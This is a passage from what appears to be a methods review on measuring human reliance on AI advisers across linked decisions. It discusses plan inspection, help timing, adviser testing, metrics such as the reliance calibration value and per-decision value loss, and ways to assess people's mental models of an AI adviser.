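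The courier's task shows how much this can change the advice. Suppose the courier has just sorted the van in the first hour. In each later hour, there is a probability *h* that the courier follows the advice to use the new route and delivers seven parcels. Otherwise, the courier goes back to the old route and delivers four. The expected total is

2 × [7*h* + 4(1 − *h*)] = 8 + 6*h*.

A courier who never sorts delivers 12 parcels, so sorting is worthwhile only if *h* is above two-thirds. A courier who follows the advice half the time would deliver 11 parcels on average after sorting, fewer than with no advice.

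The simplest way to label recommendations right or wrong is to assume the best possible play afterwards, then check which labels would change if participants followed advice only as often as they did in a pilot. If many labels would change, a participant who rejects "right" advice may be sensibly allowing for how they tend to play later.

### Complete plans

A complete plan solves part of the tip's problem by spelling out each step. The person can also inspect it before anything happens, which might be useful if they have time at the start but not later. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people inspect plans made by an AI agent, a language model that can use software tools. The agent planned six simulated everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency and booking a flight, then carried out the plans. Three plans were sound and three were flawed.

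The 248 participants were in four groups. One could edit the plan, one could approve or correct each action as the agent carried it out, one could do both, and one could do neither. Among participants who couldn't edit the plan, the share who trusted each plan was almost the same for flawed plans (79–97%) as for sound ones (81–97%).

These figures exaggerate how badly people judged the plans. People were asked whether a plan could produce a correct outcome, and the flawed plan for paying a credit card bill did so 78% of the time without human help. The clearest misjudgment was in the currency task, where the plan put two transactions in one step and the agent carried out only one. That plan never worked unless someone edited it, yet at least 80% of the people who couldn't edit it trusted it.

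Editing that plan helped a little, raising the success rate from zero to 10–13%. But the plan for setting an alarm was already correct, and people who could edit it succeeded less often (75–82%) than people who could not (89–95%). Approving each action helped most with planning a trip, raising the success rate from 3–6% to 22–23%. The plan for that task was sound, but the agent often picked an unsuitable itinerary when carrying it out.

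Checking a plan and checking its execution catch different mistakes, and both increased participants' workload. The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, a much weaker model than current ones, so its error rates are out of date. Flaws in a plausible plan may well remain hard to spot, and could become harder to spot as they become rarer. A timed study would also have to count the time people spend editing plans that were already good.

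A plan for linked decisions can also go out of date partway through. If a road closes after the courier has sorted the van, the rest of the plan may no longer apply. The experimenter must then either leave the old plan on the screen, which tests whether people notice that it is out of date, or replace it with a new one based on the current state, which makes the plan more like a series of single recommendations.

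### Help on request or on a timer

Experimenters often show advice at every step, but outside the laboratory people often ask for help only when they are stuck. *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (Luo, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of providing help in Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides cars out of the way to free a red one. Of the 66 participants, 22 could press a button for help, 22 received help automatically after a period of inactivity, and 22 had no help. Before seeing each puzzle, participants in the automatic group chose how long the AI would wait before helping. Participants in both groups with help also chose how many moves the AI would make for them.

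Each puzzle began with a budget of $3, which fell by a cent a second and five cents for every AI move. Players earned a bonus equal to their average remaining budget. An AI move took up to a second, so it cost about as much as six seconds of the player's own time. Asking for help was therefore worthwhile for players who expected to take longer than that to find an equally good move. The prices also prevented players from leaving everything to the AI, because the 55 moves needed for the hardest puzzle would have cost more than $3.

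All three groups made similar progress on the puzzles, but with only 22 people in each, the study could have missed a moderate difference. The timer group rated the AI's helpfulness at 5.0 out of 7 on average, and the button group rated it at 4.1 (p = .097). The gap became significant when Luo and colleagues adjusted for how often people had used help (p = .028) or how much progress they had made (p = .039). But the type of help may have affected both help use and progress, and adjusting for something the treatment affects can create a false difference. The researchers also tested five sets of ratings with three adjustments each, which made a chance finding more likely. The result is a reason to try timed help, but not strong evidence that people prefer it.

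Timed help is also harder to interpret as reliance than help requested with a button, which leaves a clear record of when the person asked. Pauses do give some indication of when people need help. In the button group, a typical pause before a request was longer than about 92% of the same player's pauses between actions. But a player who pauses may be planning several moves ahead. If the AI then moves the cars, it changes the state the player was planning for, and the log records help that the player may not have wanted.

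The software could also decide when to give advice. *When not to help* (2025) models an adviser that gives or withholds advice at each step, depending on how hard the decision is and whether the person is still following its advice. Such an adviser could stay silent on easy decisions to save the person's attention for hard ones. But the model assumes that the advice is never wrong, so it doesn't cover cases where silence would also protect people from bad advice.

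### Planned mistakes and trained ones

To study overreliance, an experimenter needs an adviser that is sometimes wrong. In a one-step task, the experimenter can easily choose in advance which items will have wrong advice. This is harder when decisions are linked, because participants' earlier choices lead them to different states. For example, a courier who follows wrong advice to sort the van delivers one fewer parcel if the advice comes in the second hour and four fewer if it comes in the third. The adviser can't give this advice to a courier who has already sorted the van.

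One solution is to plan mistakes by how much they hurt performance instead of by their content. At randomly chosen steps, the software would calculate the value of every action in the participant's current state and recommend one that loses, say, one or two parcels. If no action loses that amount, it would wait until the next step. This gives everyone mistakes of similar importance, but it works only if the experimenter can calculate the values. If the aim is to see whether people learn where the adviser errs, the mistakes should also follow a visible rule, like the one involving small circles in the assembly-line game.

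A trained system makes more realistic mistakes, but it tends to make them in difficult states, where people also struggle. A participant who follows its bad advice there might have made the same choice alone. Using a less trained version to get more mistakes doesn't remove this problem and can change which states participants reach.

If an experimenter makes up the confidence scores and gives all wrong advice a low one, participants can do well just by reading the score. It is more realistic to calibrate the scores, so that advice shown with 80% confidence is right about 80% of the time. With a trained system, the score often comes from the probability that the network assigns to the action it chooses, as in the carrier game. This probability measures how strongly the network favours that action over the others, which may be quite different from the chance that the action is right.

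### When people take the adviser somewhere new

An AI system that learns a game without people mostly encounters states that its own play leads to. When a person rejects a recommendation, the next state may be one that the system has rarely or never encountered. Its advice may then get worse without a drop in its confidence score. This can't happen in a one-step task.

If a person rejects one recommendation in five, the chance of accepting seven in a row is 0.8⁷, or about 21%. Some rejections make little difference, and training usually includes some random moves that take the system off its usual path. But random moves early in training don't necessarily resemble what a cautious or confused person does.

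The scores can mislead even in a familiar state. The AI in the wildfire game learned without any people involved, and each score estimates the result if the AI also makes all the later moves. So an action that is excellent when followed by a difficult sequence of moves can score higher than a safer action that would work better for a person. This is the courier's adherence problem again, and more training of the same kind wouldn't fix it.

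The best evidence that training an AI without people causes trouble comes from games in which the AI is a partner. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) reports that systems trained this way did poorly in Overcooked when paired with a simulated person or with real people. One remedy is to train with a simulated person. The paper notes that this might help just because the simulated person behaves less predictably and so exposes the system to more states, whether or not the behaviour is realistic. If so, an experimenter could get much of the benefit without collecting human data. A more elaborate remedy, described in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024), is to generate many different training partners from recorded play by people or computer players.

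An experimenter can also avoid the problem of unfamiliar states by choosing a task small enough for the AI to solve from any state. In the Rush Hour study, the AI calculated the shortest solution from whatever state the puzzle was in. Its moves were always part of a shortest solution, though some participants thought they were random.

### Testing an adviser before the study

The cheapest test uses a computer player that follows the advice but departs from it at a set rate. The experimenter runs many games at each rate and checks how often the adviser recommends the best action in the states that result. Where the best action is too hard to calculate, the experimenter can play out each option many times from the same state and compare the average scores. Invented results for a faulty adviser might look like this:

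| Departures from advice | Recommendations that are best | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 90% |
| 1 in 5 | 82% | 89% |
| 1 in 2 | 60% | 88% |

The adviser is accurate and its confidence is justified when people always follow its advice. Among people who reject half of its advice, it is wrong 40% of the time but appears almost as confident as before. An experimenter who missed this might conclude that these participants were bad at judging advice, when they had actually received worse advice.

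The computer player's departures should resemble those of real people as closely as possible. Before their main study, Straitouri and colleagues had 30 volunteers play 200 wildfire games without help. For each starting position, they looked for a simple strategy that scored about as well as the volunteers had, then simulated players who used that strategy to choose from the shortlist. The simulations suggested margins between 0 and 0.3, and the best margin with real participants fell inside that range. However, players can get the same score in very different ways, so simulated players who match people's scores may not reach the same states. Comparing the states would be a stricter check.

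A system trained with simulated people also needs testing with different ones. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) describes training with 16 partners of varied style and skill, then testing with a separate set of 16. The tests in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* used both new partners and new environments. An advice study that varies difficulty between games should also test with both, because an adviser that handles unusual players on a familiar map may still fail when the map changes too.

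The last step is a pilot in which people receive the advice, because advice changes which states they reach, and recordings of people playing alone can't show this change. Bastani and colleagues had to assume the change would be small when they chose their tips. They report that it was, but a single tip disturbs a game less than a recommendation at every step. The 2019 Overcooked paper suggests periodically collecting new games between people and the current version of the system, then retraining the simulated person on them. For an advice study, one or two rounds may be enough to find the worst faults. The experimenter should then stop changing the adviser before the main study begins, so that all participants receive advice from the same system.

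## Measuring reliance across linked decisions

After choosing the adviser, the researcher must decide how to measure reliance from the record of each game. The simplest measure is the *acceptance rate*, the share of suggestions that the player carries out. It is the agreement rate from one-step experiments, calculated over the steps of an episode, and it requires only a log of the adviser's suggestions and the player's actions. The *switching rate*, the share of disagreements in which the player drops their own choice for the adviser's, also requires a record of what the player intended to do before seeing the advice.

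### Acceptance and switching

The two rates can give very different impressions of the same people. In one task in *More Isn't Always Better*, participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend, with advice from a single AI system. Their final answers matched the AI's 80% of the time, but they switched on only 33% of disagreements. If nobody who already agreed with the AI moved away from it, about 70% of first answers must have matched the AI's before anyone saw it:

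0.70 + 0.30 × 0.33 ≈ 0.80.

In most cases where people accepted the AI's recommendation, therefore, they already agreed with it. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examined ten datasets, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes, and found that people and AI systems disagreed in only about a third of cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own.

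A switching rate doesn't show whether people switched at the right times. In one task in *More Isn't Always Better*, participants predicted whether one person at a speed-dating event would want to meet another again. When they disagreed with the single AI adviser, they switched to its answer 42% of the time when it was right and 44% of the time when it was wrong. The overall rate of 43% doesn't show that they were no better than chance at choosing when to switch. Raees and Papangelis's review excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, because none of these shows whether reliance was appropriate.

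Asking people for a first answer at every step uses up much of their time when a clock is running. In the first experiment in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, people with timers on the screen took 56 seconds per puzzle when they answered before seeing the advice and 39 when they saw it from the start. An extra 17 seconds would take more than half of the 30 seconds players have for each decision in the carrier game. The battle would also continue while they gave their first answer, so the advice might apply to a different situation from the one they had answered about. Holstein and colleagues showed each photograph and the AI's label together, so their timed experiment has no first answers to use in calculating switching.

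One compromise is to stop the clock at one randomly chosen step per game and ask for a first answer. With 40 players and six games each, this gives 240 first answers. If players and the adviser disagree a third of the time, about 80 of those answers are useful, which is enough to estimate an overall rate but not a separate rate for each player.

Researchers can also infer switching by comparing advised players with a group that has no adviser, much as Tejeda and colleagues did with assisted and unassisted blocks. This comparison is fair only if both groups face the same state. In a cascaded task, they are certain to do so only at the first decision or when the experimenter starts both groups from the same saved position.

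### The reliance calibration value

In their 2025 design for the carrier game, Parakh and colleagues proposed a measure that avoids first answers by using the adviser's confidence scores. The *reliance calibration value* (RCV) is

(confident suggestions accepted + unconfident suggestions rejected) / all suggestions.

They calculate it separately for each adviser in each game. This invented game has seven suggestions, and counts a suggestion as confident if its score is at least 80%:

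| Suggestion | Confidence | Player | Adds to the RCV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | Accepts | Yes |
| 2 | 90% | Accepts | Yes |
| 3 | 85% | Rejects | No |
| 4 | 75% | Accepts | No |
| 5 | 60% | Rejects | Yes |
| 6 | 90% | Accepts | Yes |
| 7 | 55% | Accepts | No |

The player's RCV is 4/7, or 0.57. With a cut-off of 70%, the fourth suggestion would also count, raising the value to 5/7, or 0.71. Parakh and colleagues don't specify a cut-off, so researchers using the measure should fix one before looking at the results.

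A player can get a high value while ignoring the confidence scores. If six of the seven suggestions are confident, a player who accepts everything scores 6/7, or 0.86. A player who rejects the unconfident suggestion and one confident one also scores 0.86, although they may have paid close attention to the confidence scores. Averaging the acceptance rate for confident suggestions and the rejection rate for unconfident ones separates the two players. The first gets (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5 and the second gets (5/6 + 1)/2 = 0.92. With only one unconfident suggestion in a game, though, the rejection rate can only be 0 or 1, so the researcher would have to combine several games.

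This weakness also affects the hypothesis that people with a higher RCV trust the AI more. If most suggestions are confident, the RCV is nearly the same as the acceptance rate. A correlation with trust might then show only that people who trust an adviser accept more of its advice.

The RCV also treats confidence as correctness, so a player who spots and rejects a confident but wrong suggestion loses credit. In the carrier game this could penalise good play, because the best results came from sending defenders later and more gradually than the defence adviser recommended. Players who reject a lot of advice may also reach states where the confidence scores are no longer accurate.

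Finally, a player can get credit for accepting a confident suggestion that they would have followed anyway. The carrier experiment partly addresses this because half of its players never saw the confidence scores. The software still recorded the scores, so it can calculate an RCV for these players that reading the scores could not have affected. Only the difference between the two groups could show that displaying confidence improved reliance.

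### Equal acceptance, unequal harm

Acceptance, switching and the RCV all give every decision the same weight. Suppose two players each receive three good suggestions and reject one, choosing an alternative that loses 6 points for the first player and 1 point for the second. Both have an acceptance rate of 67%, but if they otherwise play perfectly, the first finishes 6 points below the best possible score and the second finishes 1 point below.

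Guo and colleagues argue for measuring mistakes by the loss they cause. If the person and the AI are equally likely to be right, departing from some ideal acceptance rate is harmless because it makes no difference which of them the person follows. They divide the avoidable loss into *reliance loss*, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and *discrimination loss*, which comes from following it on the wrong occasions.

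Suppose a person and an AI disagree on ten questions, each with two possible answers and worth one point. The AI is right on six and the person on four, and the available clues would let an ideal decision-maker answer all ten correctly. Always following the AI would earn 6 points, so combining the two could add up to 4 points.

Alice accepts the AI's answer on six questions, the ideal number, but two of the six answers are wrong. She scores 6, no better than if she had accepted everything. Bella accepts only four answers, all of them right, and scores 8. An ideal decision-maker limited to four acceptances would also score 8, so Bella's loss of 2 points, half of the 4 available, is entirely reliance loss. Alice's loss of 4 points is entirely discrimination loss, because she accepted the ideal number of answers.

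This method was built for one-step tasks and requires the person's own answer to every question. When decisions are linked, judging a choice also means counting its effect on later steps.

### Adding up the losses in an episode

In a cascaded task, the researcher can calculate what each decision cost by comparing it with the best action in the same state. Let *V*(*s*ₜ) be the best total that a player can still expect from state *s*ₜ, and let *Q*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) be the value of the action they took. The loss at that step is

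*ℓ*ₜ = *V*(*s*ₜ) − *Q*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ).

The losses add up exactly to the player's expected shortfall from best play:

*V*(*s*₁) − E[Σₜ *r*ₜ] = E[Σₜ *ℓ*ₜ],

where *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t* and E means the average over chance. To see why, note that the value of an action is its reward plus the best total available from the next state. On average, then, the loss at step *t* is *V*(*s*ₜ) − *r*ₜ − *V*(*s*ₜ₊₁). When the losses are added together, each *V* after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. What remains is the best expected total at the start, minus the rewards that the player actually earned.

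This is a case of the *performance difference lemma*, which *Slowly Changing Adversarial Bandit Algorithms are Efficient for Discounted MDPs* (2022) credits to Kakade and Langford. *Beyond No Regret* (2021) proves a version for a fixed number of steps that sums differences over the states the best strategy would visit. Swapping the best strategy with the player's gives the version here, which uses the states the player visited.

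The courier with the badly loaded van shows how this works. Best play delivers 14 parcels.

| What the courier does | Loss in hour 1 | Loss in hour 2 | Loss in hour 3 | Total loss | Parcels delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts in hour 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| Sorts in hour 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Sorts in hour 1, then uses the old route | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 8 |

Two of the couriers each deliver eight parcels, so we can't tell their mistakes apart from the final result alone. One should have sorted the van earlier or not at all. The other was right to sort it but then failed to use the new route.

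The same values show whether overruling the adviser helped. If the recommended action would lose 3 points and the player's choice loses 1, the player gained 2 points by overruling the adviser. These gains don't add up to the difference between the player's result and the result of following all the advice, because each value assumes best play afterwards and the adviser may not always recommend the best action.

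To calculate losses, the researcher needs a complete record of the state at every decision and the value of every action available in it. Parakh and Feigh recorded the suggestions, the players' actions, the time taken for each decision and the final score. To rebuild a state in their game, the software would also have to record the launch time, health and position of each of the player's aircraft, and the same details for the enemy. Launch time matters because each of the player's aircraft stays active for at most two minutes after launch.

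### When best play is unknown

The lemma holds for any pair of strategies, so a strong computer player can replace best play as the benchmark. *V* is then the expected result if the computer player makes every move from a given state, and *Q* is the expected result if the person makes one move and the computer player makes the rest. The losses add up to the person's shortfall relative to the computer player. Some losses can be negative, because the person may find a better move than the computer player would have made.

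Chess researchers already score moves by how much worse they are than the best move available. In an example from *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020), a chess program put White's advantage at 1.14 pawns after Black's queen move and at 0.95 after the move it rated best, a loss of 0.19 of a pawn for Black. But Ismail (2023) points out in *Human and Machine Intelligence in n-Person Games with Partial Knowledge* that losing a pawn's worth of advantage matters much less in a winning position than in an equal one. He therefore measures losses in expected results, with a win usually worth one point, and adds them up over a game.

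By this measure, Magnus Carlsen lost an average of 0.41 points per game in world championship matches, and Wilhelm Steinitz, the first champion, lost 1.3. A player can lose more than one point in a game because the opponent's mistakes restore some of the points already lost. The best chess programs had negative totals, which Ismail takes as a sign that they were stronger than the programs used to evaluate them. A negative total for a carrier player would likewise be a reason to look for a better reference player.

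A researcher should also check that lower losses go with better results. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) did this for nearly a million moves in the board game Go, using a strong AI to evaluate them. The average gap between a player's move and the AI's was 3.43 for players who won and 3.88 for those who lost. The difference is in the expected direction but small compared with the variation between moves (*d* = 0.084). In a game with seven decisions, a researcher would learn little about one player's single game from a measure this noisy.

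If there is no strong computer player, the researcher can use the same kind of repeated simulation as for testing an adviser, with a moderately good player making the later moves. The averages contain random error, so the highest one tends to be too high. Suppose six actions are equally good and each estimate has a standard error of 1 point. The highest estimate will be about 1.3 points too high on average, so a player who makes no mistakes will appear to lose about 1.3 points per decision, or about nine points over seven decisions. The researcher can remove this bias by using one set of simulations to pick the best action and a fresh set to estimate its value.

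### Following part of the advice

Suppose the defence adviser recommends sending three aircraft and the player sends two. An exact-match rule counts this as a rejection, the same as sending none. A common alternative for numerical advice is the *weight of advice*, the share of the distance from the first answer to the advice that the person moves:

(final − first) / (advice − first).

The result depends on what the player first meant to do:

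| First intention | Weight of advice | What the player did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 aircraft | 0.5 | Moved halfway to the advice |
| 2 aircraft | 0 | Kept to their first intention |
| 3 aircraft | Undefined | Agreed at first, then moved away |
| 4 aircraft | 2 | Moved past the advice |

Researchers often reduce values above 1 to 1, which would record the last player as following the advice completely. They also leave out cases where the first answer was close to the advice, because small changes then produce large ratios. With only five aircraft, most first answers are close to the advice.

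How a study combines rounds can reverse its result. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants revised forecasts after advice from an "enterprise AI", a "personal AI" or a human expert. The weight of advice was 0.38, 0.41 and 0.44 respectively when averaged within each participant and then across participants. A regression on all the rounds together gave 0.65, 0.55 and 0.55, which moved the enterprise AI from last to first. The regression gives more influence to rounds in which the first forecast was far from the advice. Researchers should choose one method in advance and report the other as a check.

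When participants give no answer before seeing the advice, the obvious measure of reliance is the distance between the advice and their final choice, but this may mostly reflect where they started. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), 400 participants chose a pension portfolio before and after receiving a recommendation. Those who started 10 points further from the recommendation ended about 9 points further from it, so a small final distance was weak evidence that the advice had persuaded anyone. A simpler option is to count choices close to the advice separately from exact matches, as *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) does for clinicians' treatment plans.

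Linked decisions make reliance harder to measure in two ways. First, a player who sends two aircraft now and a third a minute later has followed the advice to send three, but late, and a step-by-step comparison may record two rejections. Second, players can't always follow the advice. A player with only two aircraft left can't send three, and because there are only five aircraft, no player can accept both suggestions if both advisers ask for three at the same time. The software should record which suggestions were possible to follow, and the acceptance rate should leave out the rest.

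The loss at that step, *ℓ*ₜ, separately measures how much a partial response matters, without needing a rule for which responses count as close enough. Sending two aircraft instead of three may make no difference against one weak enemy but a large difference against two strong ones.

### Counting the work that AI saves

All these measures assume that the AI makes separate suggestions. In longer work with a chatbot or coding tool, people may ask for a plan, use half of it and rewrite the rest. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, measure reliance in such work by estimating how many steps it would have taken without the AI. If the person took *n* steps and would have needed *m* without help, the score is

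(*m* − *n*) / *m*.

Software first records keystrokes, clicks and screenshots and groups them into steps, such as writing a function or testing a page. A language model then replaces each step that involved AI with the steps an average person would have needed without it. For example, suppose a developer takes ten steps, two of them with AI, and those two would have taken four and six steps without it. The unaided workflow has 8 + 4 + 6 = 18 steps. The developer did 8 of them without AI, so the score is 8/18, or 0.44.

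To test the score, Padmakumar and colleagues asked 40 freelance developers to build small web applications with any AI tools they liked, giving half of them one hour and the other half four. The average score was 0.451 in the one-hour group and 0.308 in the four-hour group (p = .018). The one-hour group also reused the AI's output directly in more of the labelled interactions (25.6%, against 11.9%) and rejected it in fewer (15.6%, against 22.8%).

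The groups did not differ significantly on simpler measures such as the number of interactions with the AI, the share of time spent using it, and the developers' own ratings of their mental workload (3.63 against 3.56, p = .881). The share of code that came from the AI was higher with the short deadline (15.2% against 5.2%), but this difference was not significant either (p = .072).

However, another simple count, the share of steps that involved AI, did differ between the groups. It was 16.4% with the short deadline and 9.7% with the long one (p = .03). This count uses the same recordings but doesn't require an estimate of what people would have done alone, so the experiment is weak evidence that the estimate is necessary.

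Both groups took a similar number of steps with the AI, averaging 17 with the short deadline and 18 with the long one. Based on the average scores and total steps (150 and 176), the AI saved very roughly 120 steps in the short-deadline group and 80 in the long-deadline group. By this estimate, developers in a hurry gave the AI bigger jobs but didn't use it more often.

Those numbers depend on how well the language model simulates unaided work. Human judges rated over 85% of a sample of its replacement steps as at least moderately plausible, but a plausible step isn't necessarily what a particular developer would have done. The test also counts a higher score under time pressure as evidence that the score works, which assumes that time pressure increases reliance. Experiments on time pressure have had conflicting results, so this one can't both validate the score and confirm the effect.

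Padmakumar and colleagues also looked for the point at which reliance becomes too high, by testing how well developers understood their own code afterwards. Among all developers, higher reliance scores went with slightly worse understanding (r = −.145). The correlation strengthened to −.440 when they left out a group with fairly high reliance scores and good understanding, some of whom had used the AI to learn. Leaving out people who don't fit a trend will strengthen almost any trend, so a threshold based on the remaining developers needs testing on new ones.

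The score is less suited to games like the carrier game. Typing "3" takes one step with or without an adviser, so a player who copies every suggestion might score close to zero, even though every decision came from the adviser. The method also replaces one step at a time and keeps the rest of the workflow fixed, but in a cascaded task, a person without the AI might have made a different early choice and faced different work afterward.

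### Measures compared

| Measure | Data needed | Error it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | Each suggestion and action, and whether the player could follow the suggestion | Counting coincidence as reliance |
| Switching rate | The same, plus a first answer | Overlooking how the first answer changes behaviour and uses up time |
| Reliance calibration value | Suggestions, actions, confidence scores and a cut-off | Crediting people who accept everything when most advice is confident |
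| Reliance and discrimination loss | First answers, final answers and the payoff of each | Ignoring effects on later decisions |
| Value lost per decision | The full state and the value of every available action | Blaming the player for errors in the reference player or simulations |
| Distance from advice | Numerical advice and the final choice | Treating people who started close to the advice as persuaded by it |
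| Weight of advice | Numerical advice, a first answer and a final answer | Reading too much into ratios based on small gaps |
| Offloading Score | A recording of the work and an estimate of the unaided work | Treating the estimate as what the person would have done |

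## Measuring mental models and trust as they change

Game logs record what players do with advice but not why. Suppose two players in the carrier game both reject the defence adviser's suggestion to send three aircraft. One thinks the adviser recommends too many aircraft against a single enemy, and the other thinks all its advice is useless. Their acceptance rates are the same so far, but when two enemies arrive, the first player will follow the adviser and the second won't.

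Final scores don't show what people think of an AI system either. Teams can score the same while people differ considerably in how much they trust their AI partner, how well they understand it and how good they think the teamwork is. Parakh and colleagues cite an early example, a 2021 study by Siu and colleagues in which people played the cooperative card game Hanabi with AI partners.

### Four ways to ask

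The most direct way to test a player's mental model is to ask, before the advice appears, what the adviser will recommend or how likely the recommendation is to be right. These questions test different knowledge, because a player may know that the defence adviser always sends aircraft at once without knowing that this is a mistake.

In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) repeatedly asked for predictions of this kind. Their 203 participants answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions. After each set, they estimated how many questions a partner had got right, with a bonus for accurate estimates. Each participant's partner was either an AI system or another person. Two-thirds of participants then saw the partner's real score. Their estimates changed quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. Even at the end, people rated the more accurate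 AI systems about 0.6 points higher than human partners with similar scores.

Four to six sets contain 48 to 72 questions. A carrier player sees at most 42 suggestions from each adviser in six test games, and nobody marks any of them right or wrong. Many players' mental models are probably still changing when the session ends.

Questionnaires between episodes interrupt play less, but they rely on players' memory and can suggest ideas to them. A player asked whether the adviser makes more mistakes when two enemies are present may start to look for that pattern. Asking open questions first avoids this, but researchers then have to sort the answers into categories.

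The fourth method is to have people think aloud as they play. In *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting*, Gero, Ashktorab and colleagues (2020) used it with 11 people, who played a word game with an AI system alone or in pairs. One player gives one-word hints and the other guesses the target word. The most common type of remark, 18 out of 100, expressed surprise or distrust when something unexpected happened. One participant couldn't see how "chill" and "hectic" could be hints for the same word. Some people tried to justify strange hints, while others immediately blamed the AI. Participants often changed their minds about how the AI worked when they learned the target word.

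Talking takes time and attention, so thinking aloud is a poor fit for a game with a 30-second limit. Players can instead comment on a recording afterwards, but by then they know how the game ended, which may change what they remember thinking.

### Three parts of a mental model

Gero and colleagues divide a mental model of an AI system into three parts. *Local behaviour* is how the system acts in single cases. *Global behaviour* is how it acts across cases, such as whether it remembers earlier games. *Knowledge distribution* is what its knowledge does and doesn't cover. For the carrier game, Parakh and colleagues widened global behaviour to include how well an adviser does its job and whether it can recognise its own limits.

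To score people's answers, a researcher needs to know how the system behaves, which can differ from what its design suggests. WordBot, the AI that gave hints in the word game, could draw on a database with many facts about Paris, including the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre, but its hints for "Paris" were "city", "usa" and "plant". Gero and colleagues therefore analysed the hints WordBot gave. The table pairs three of their survey topics with the results of that analysis and adds a similar question for the carrier game.

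| Part | Question about WordBot | Tested behaviour | Question for the carrier game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local behaviour | Does it give many antonyms as hints? | 11% of hints were antonyms | How many aircraft will the defence adviser suggest if two enemies arrive now? |
| Global behaviour | Does it remember past games? | No | How many of its suggestions in the last game were right? |
| Knowledge distribution | Does it know about places? | 35% of its hints about places were bad | Does the defence adviser know what is happening in the enemy's region? |

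In a second study, 89 online workers played five or ten rounds as the guesser and then rated statements about WordBot. Those with lower win rates believed more strongly that it remembered past games (4.4 vs. 3.6, p = .01) and adjusted its hints after wrong guesses (4.6 vs. 3.9, p = .02). In fact, WordBot never remembered past games and rarely adjusted its hints. Gero and colleagues conclude that people who won more often had more accurate mental models. People who had played ten rounds answered no differently from those who had played five.

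However, the less successful players gave higher average ratings to all seven survey statements. Some of them may have been more inclined to agree with whatever they read. A questionnaire with equal numbers of true and false statements can separate this habit from a real misunderstanding. It is also unclear whether a good mental model helped people win or whether people who were good at the game found WordBot easier to understand.

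### Scoring the answers

When answers are numbers, the researcher can subtract the tested value from the person's estimate. Walsh (2023), in *Shared Mental Models in Human-Agent Team Decision Making*, similarly compared people's ratings of an AI system's performance with expected values. This invented example assumes that one enemy and two enemies appear equally often:

| Accuracy of the defence adviser | One enemy | Two enemies | Overall |
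|---|---|---|---|
| In tests | 80% | 50% | 65% |
| Player A's estimate | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Player B's estimate | 85% | 55% | 70% |

Player A is exactly right about the adviser's overall accuracy but wrong by 15 percentage points about its accuracy in each situation. Player B is wrong by only five points in each situation and has a much better idea of when to overrule the adviser. A questionnaire about overall accuracy alone would wrongly rank Player A above Player B.

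When decisions are linked, players also see different samples of the adviser's behaviour. If only four of the seven suggestions a player received were good, an estimate of 60% is sensible even if the adviser was right 80% of the time in tests. Researchers should compare each estimate with both the adviser's accuracy in that player's game and its accuracy in tests. An estimate that fits only the game suggests that the game was unusual, while one that fits neither suggests that the player has a poor mental model.

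### Telling people how the advisers differ

Another approach is to give people a mental model and see what changes. *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams* (Narayanan and Feigh, 2025) tested this approach with 80 online participants who managed relief for a city after a storm. In each of 12 tasks, they placed food and a generator on a map of 64 squares. One AI adviser recommended a place for the food and another for the generator. Each adviser was right half the time.

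Food needed to go where many people lived, and the generator where the power was out. Both placements also depended on flooding and off-limits areas. Participants saw only each adviser's combined map of these two hazards, not the original data.

For half of the participants, the two advisers supplied identical combined maps, which were wrong in six tasks. For the other half, the maps conflicted. There were also six tasks with a wrong map, but it came from only one adviser at a time, so a correct map was still available. Within each half, 20 people read an accurate explanation of how the advisers processed the data and how this affected the maps, and 20 did not. This table compares the informed participants with the uninformed ones:

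| Measure | Maps identical | Maps in conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of placements | No significant difference (p = .84) | Informed group worse (p < .01) |
| Time per task | Informed group faster (p < .001) | Informed group faster (p < .001) |
| Clicks to view information | Informed group made fewer (p < .001) | Informed group made fewer (p < .01) |
| Agreement with the advisers | Informed group agreed more (p < .001) | Informed group agreed more (p < .05) |
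| Appropriate reliance | No difference | No difference |

Appropriate reliance here is the share of suggestions that people handled correctly, by accepting right ones or rejecting wrong ones. The explanation made people accept more suggestions but did not increase appropriate reliance. Because half of the suggestions were wrong, acceptance of right and wrong suggestions must have risen equally. For example, a person who accepts 50% of right suggestions and 30% of wrong ones scores (50 + 70)/2 = 60%, and so does a person who accepts 70% and 50%, since (70 + 50)/2 = 60%. Narayanan and Feigh nevertheless say the explanation made people more accepting without making them follow advice blindly.

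When the maps conflicted, the uninformed group spent longer and checked more, which probably explains their better placements. Narayanan and Feigh suggest that the explanation gave the informed group an "illusion of understanding" at first, which wore off with practice. The informed group's scores rose by 1.03 points per task (standard error 0.4, p < .05), compared with 0.57 in the uninformed group (standard error 0.4, p = .14). But the difference of 0.46 has a standard error of about 0.57, so the experiment doesn't show that the informed group improved faster.

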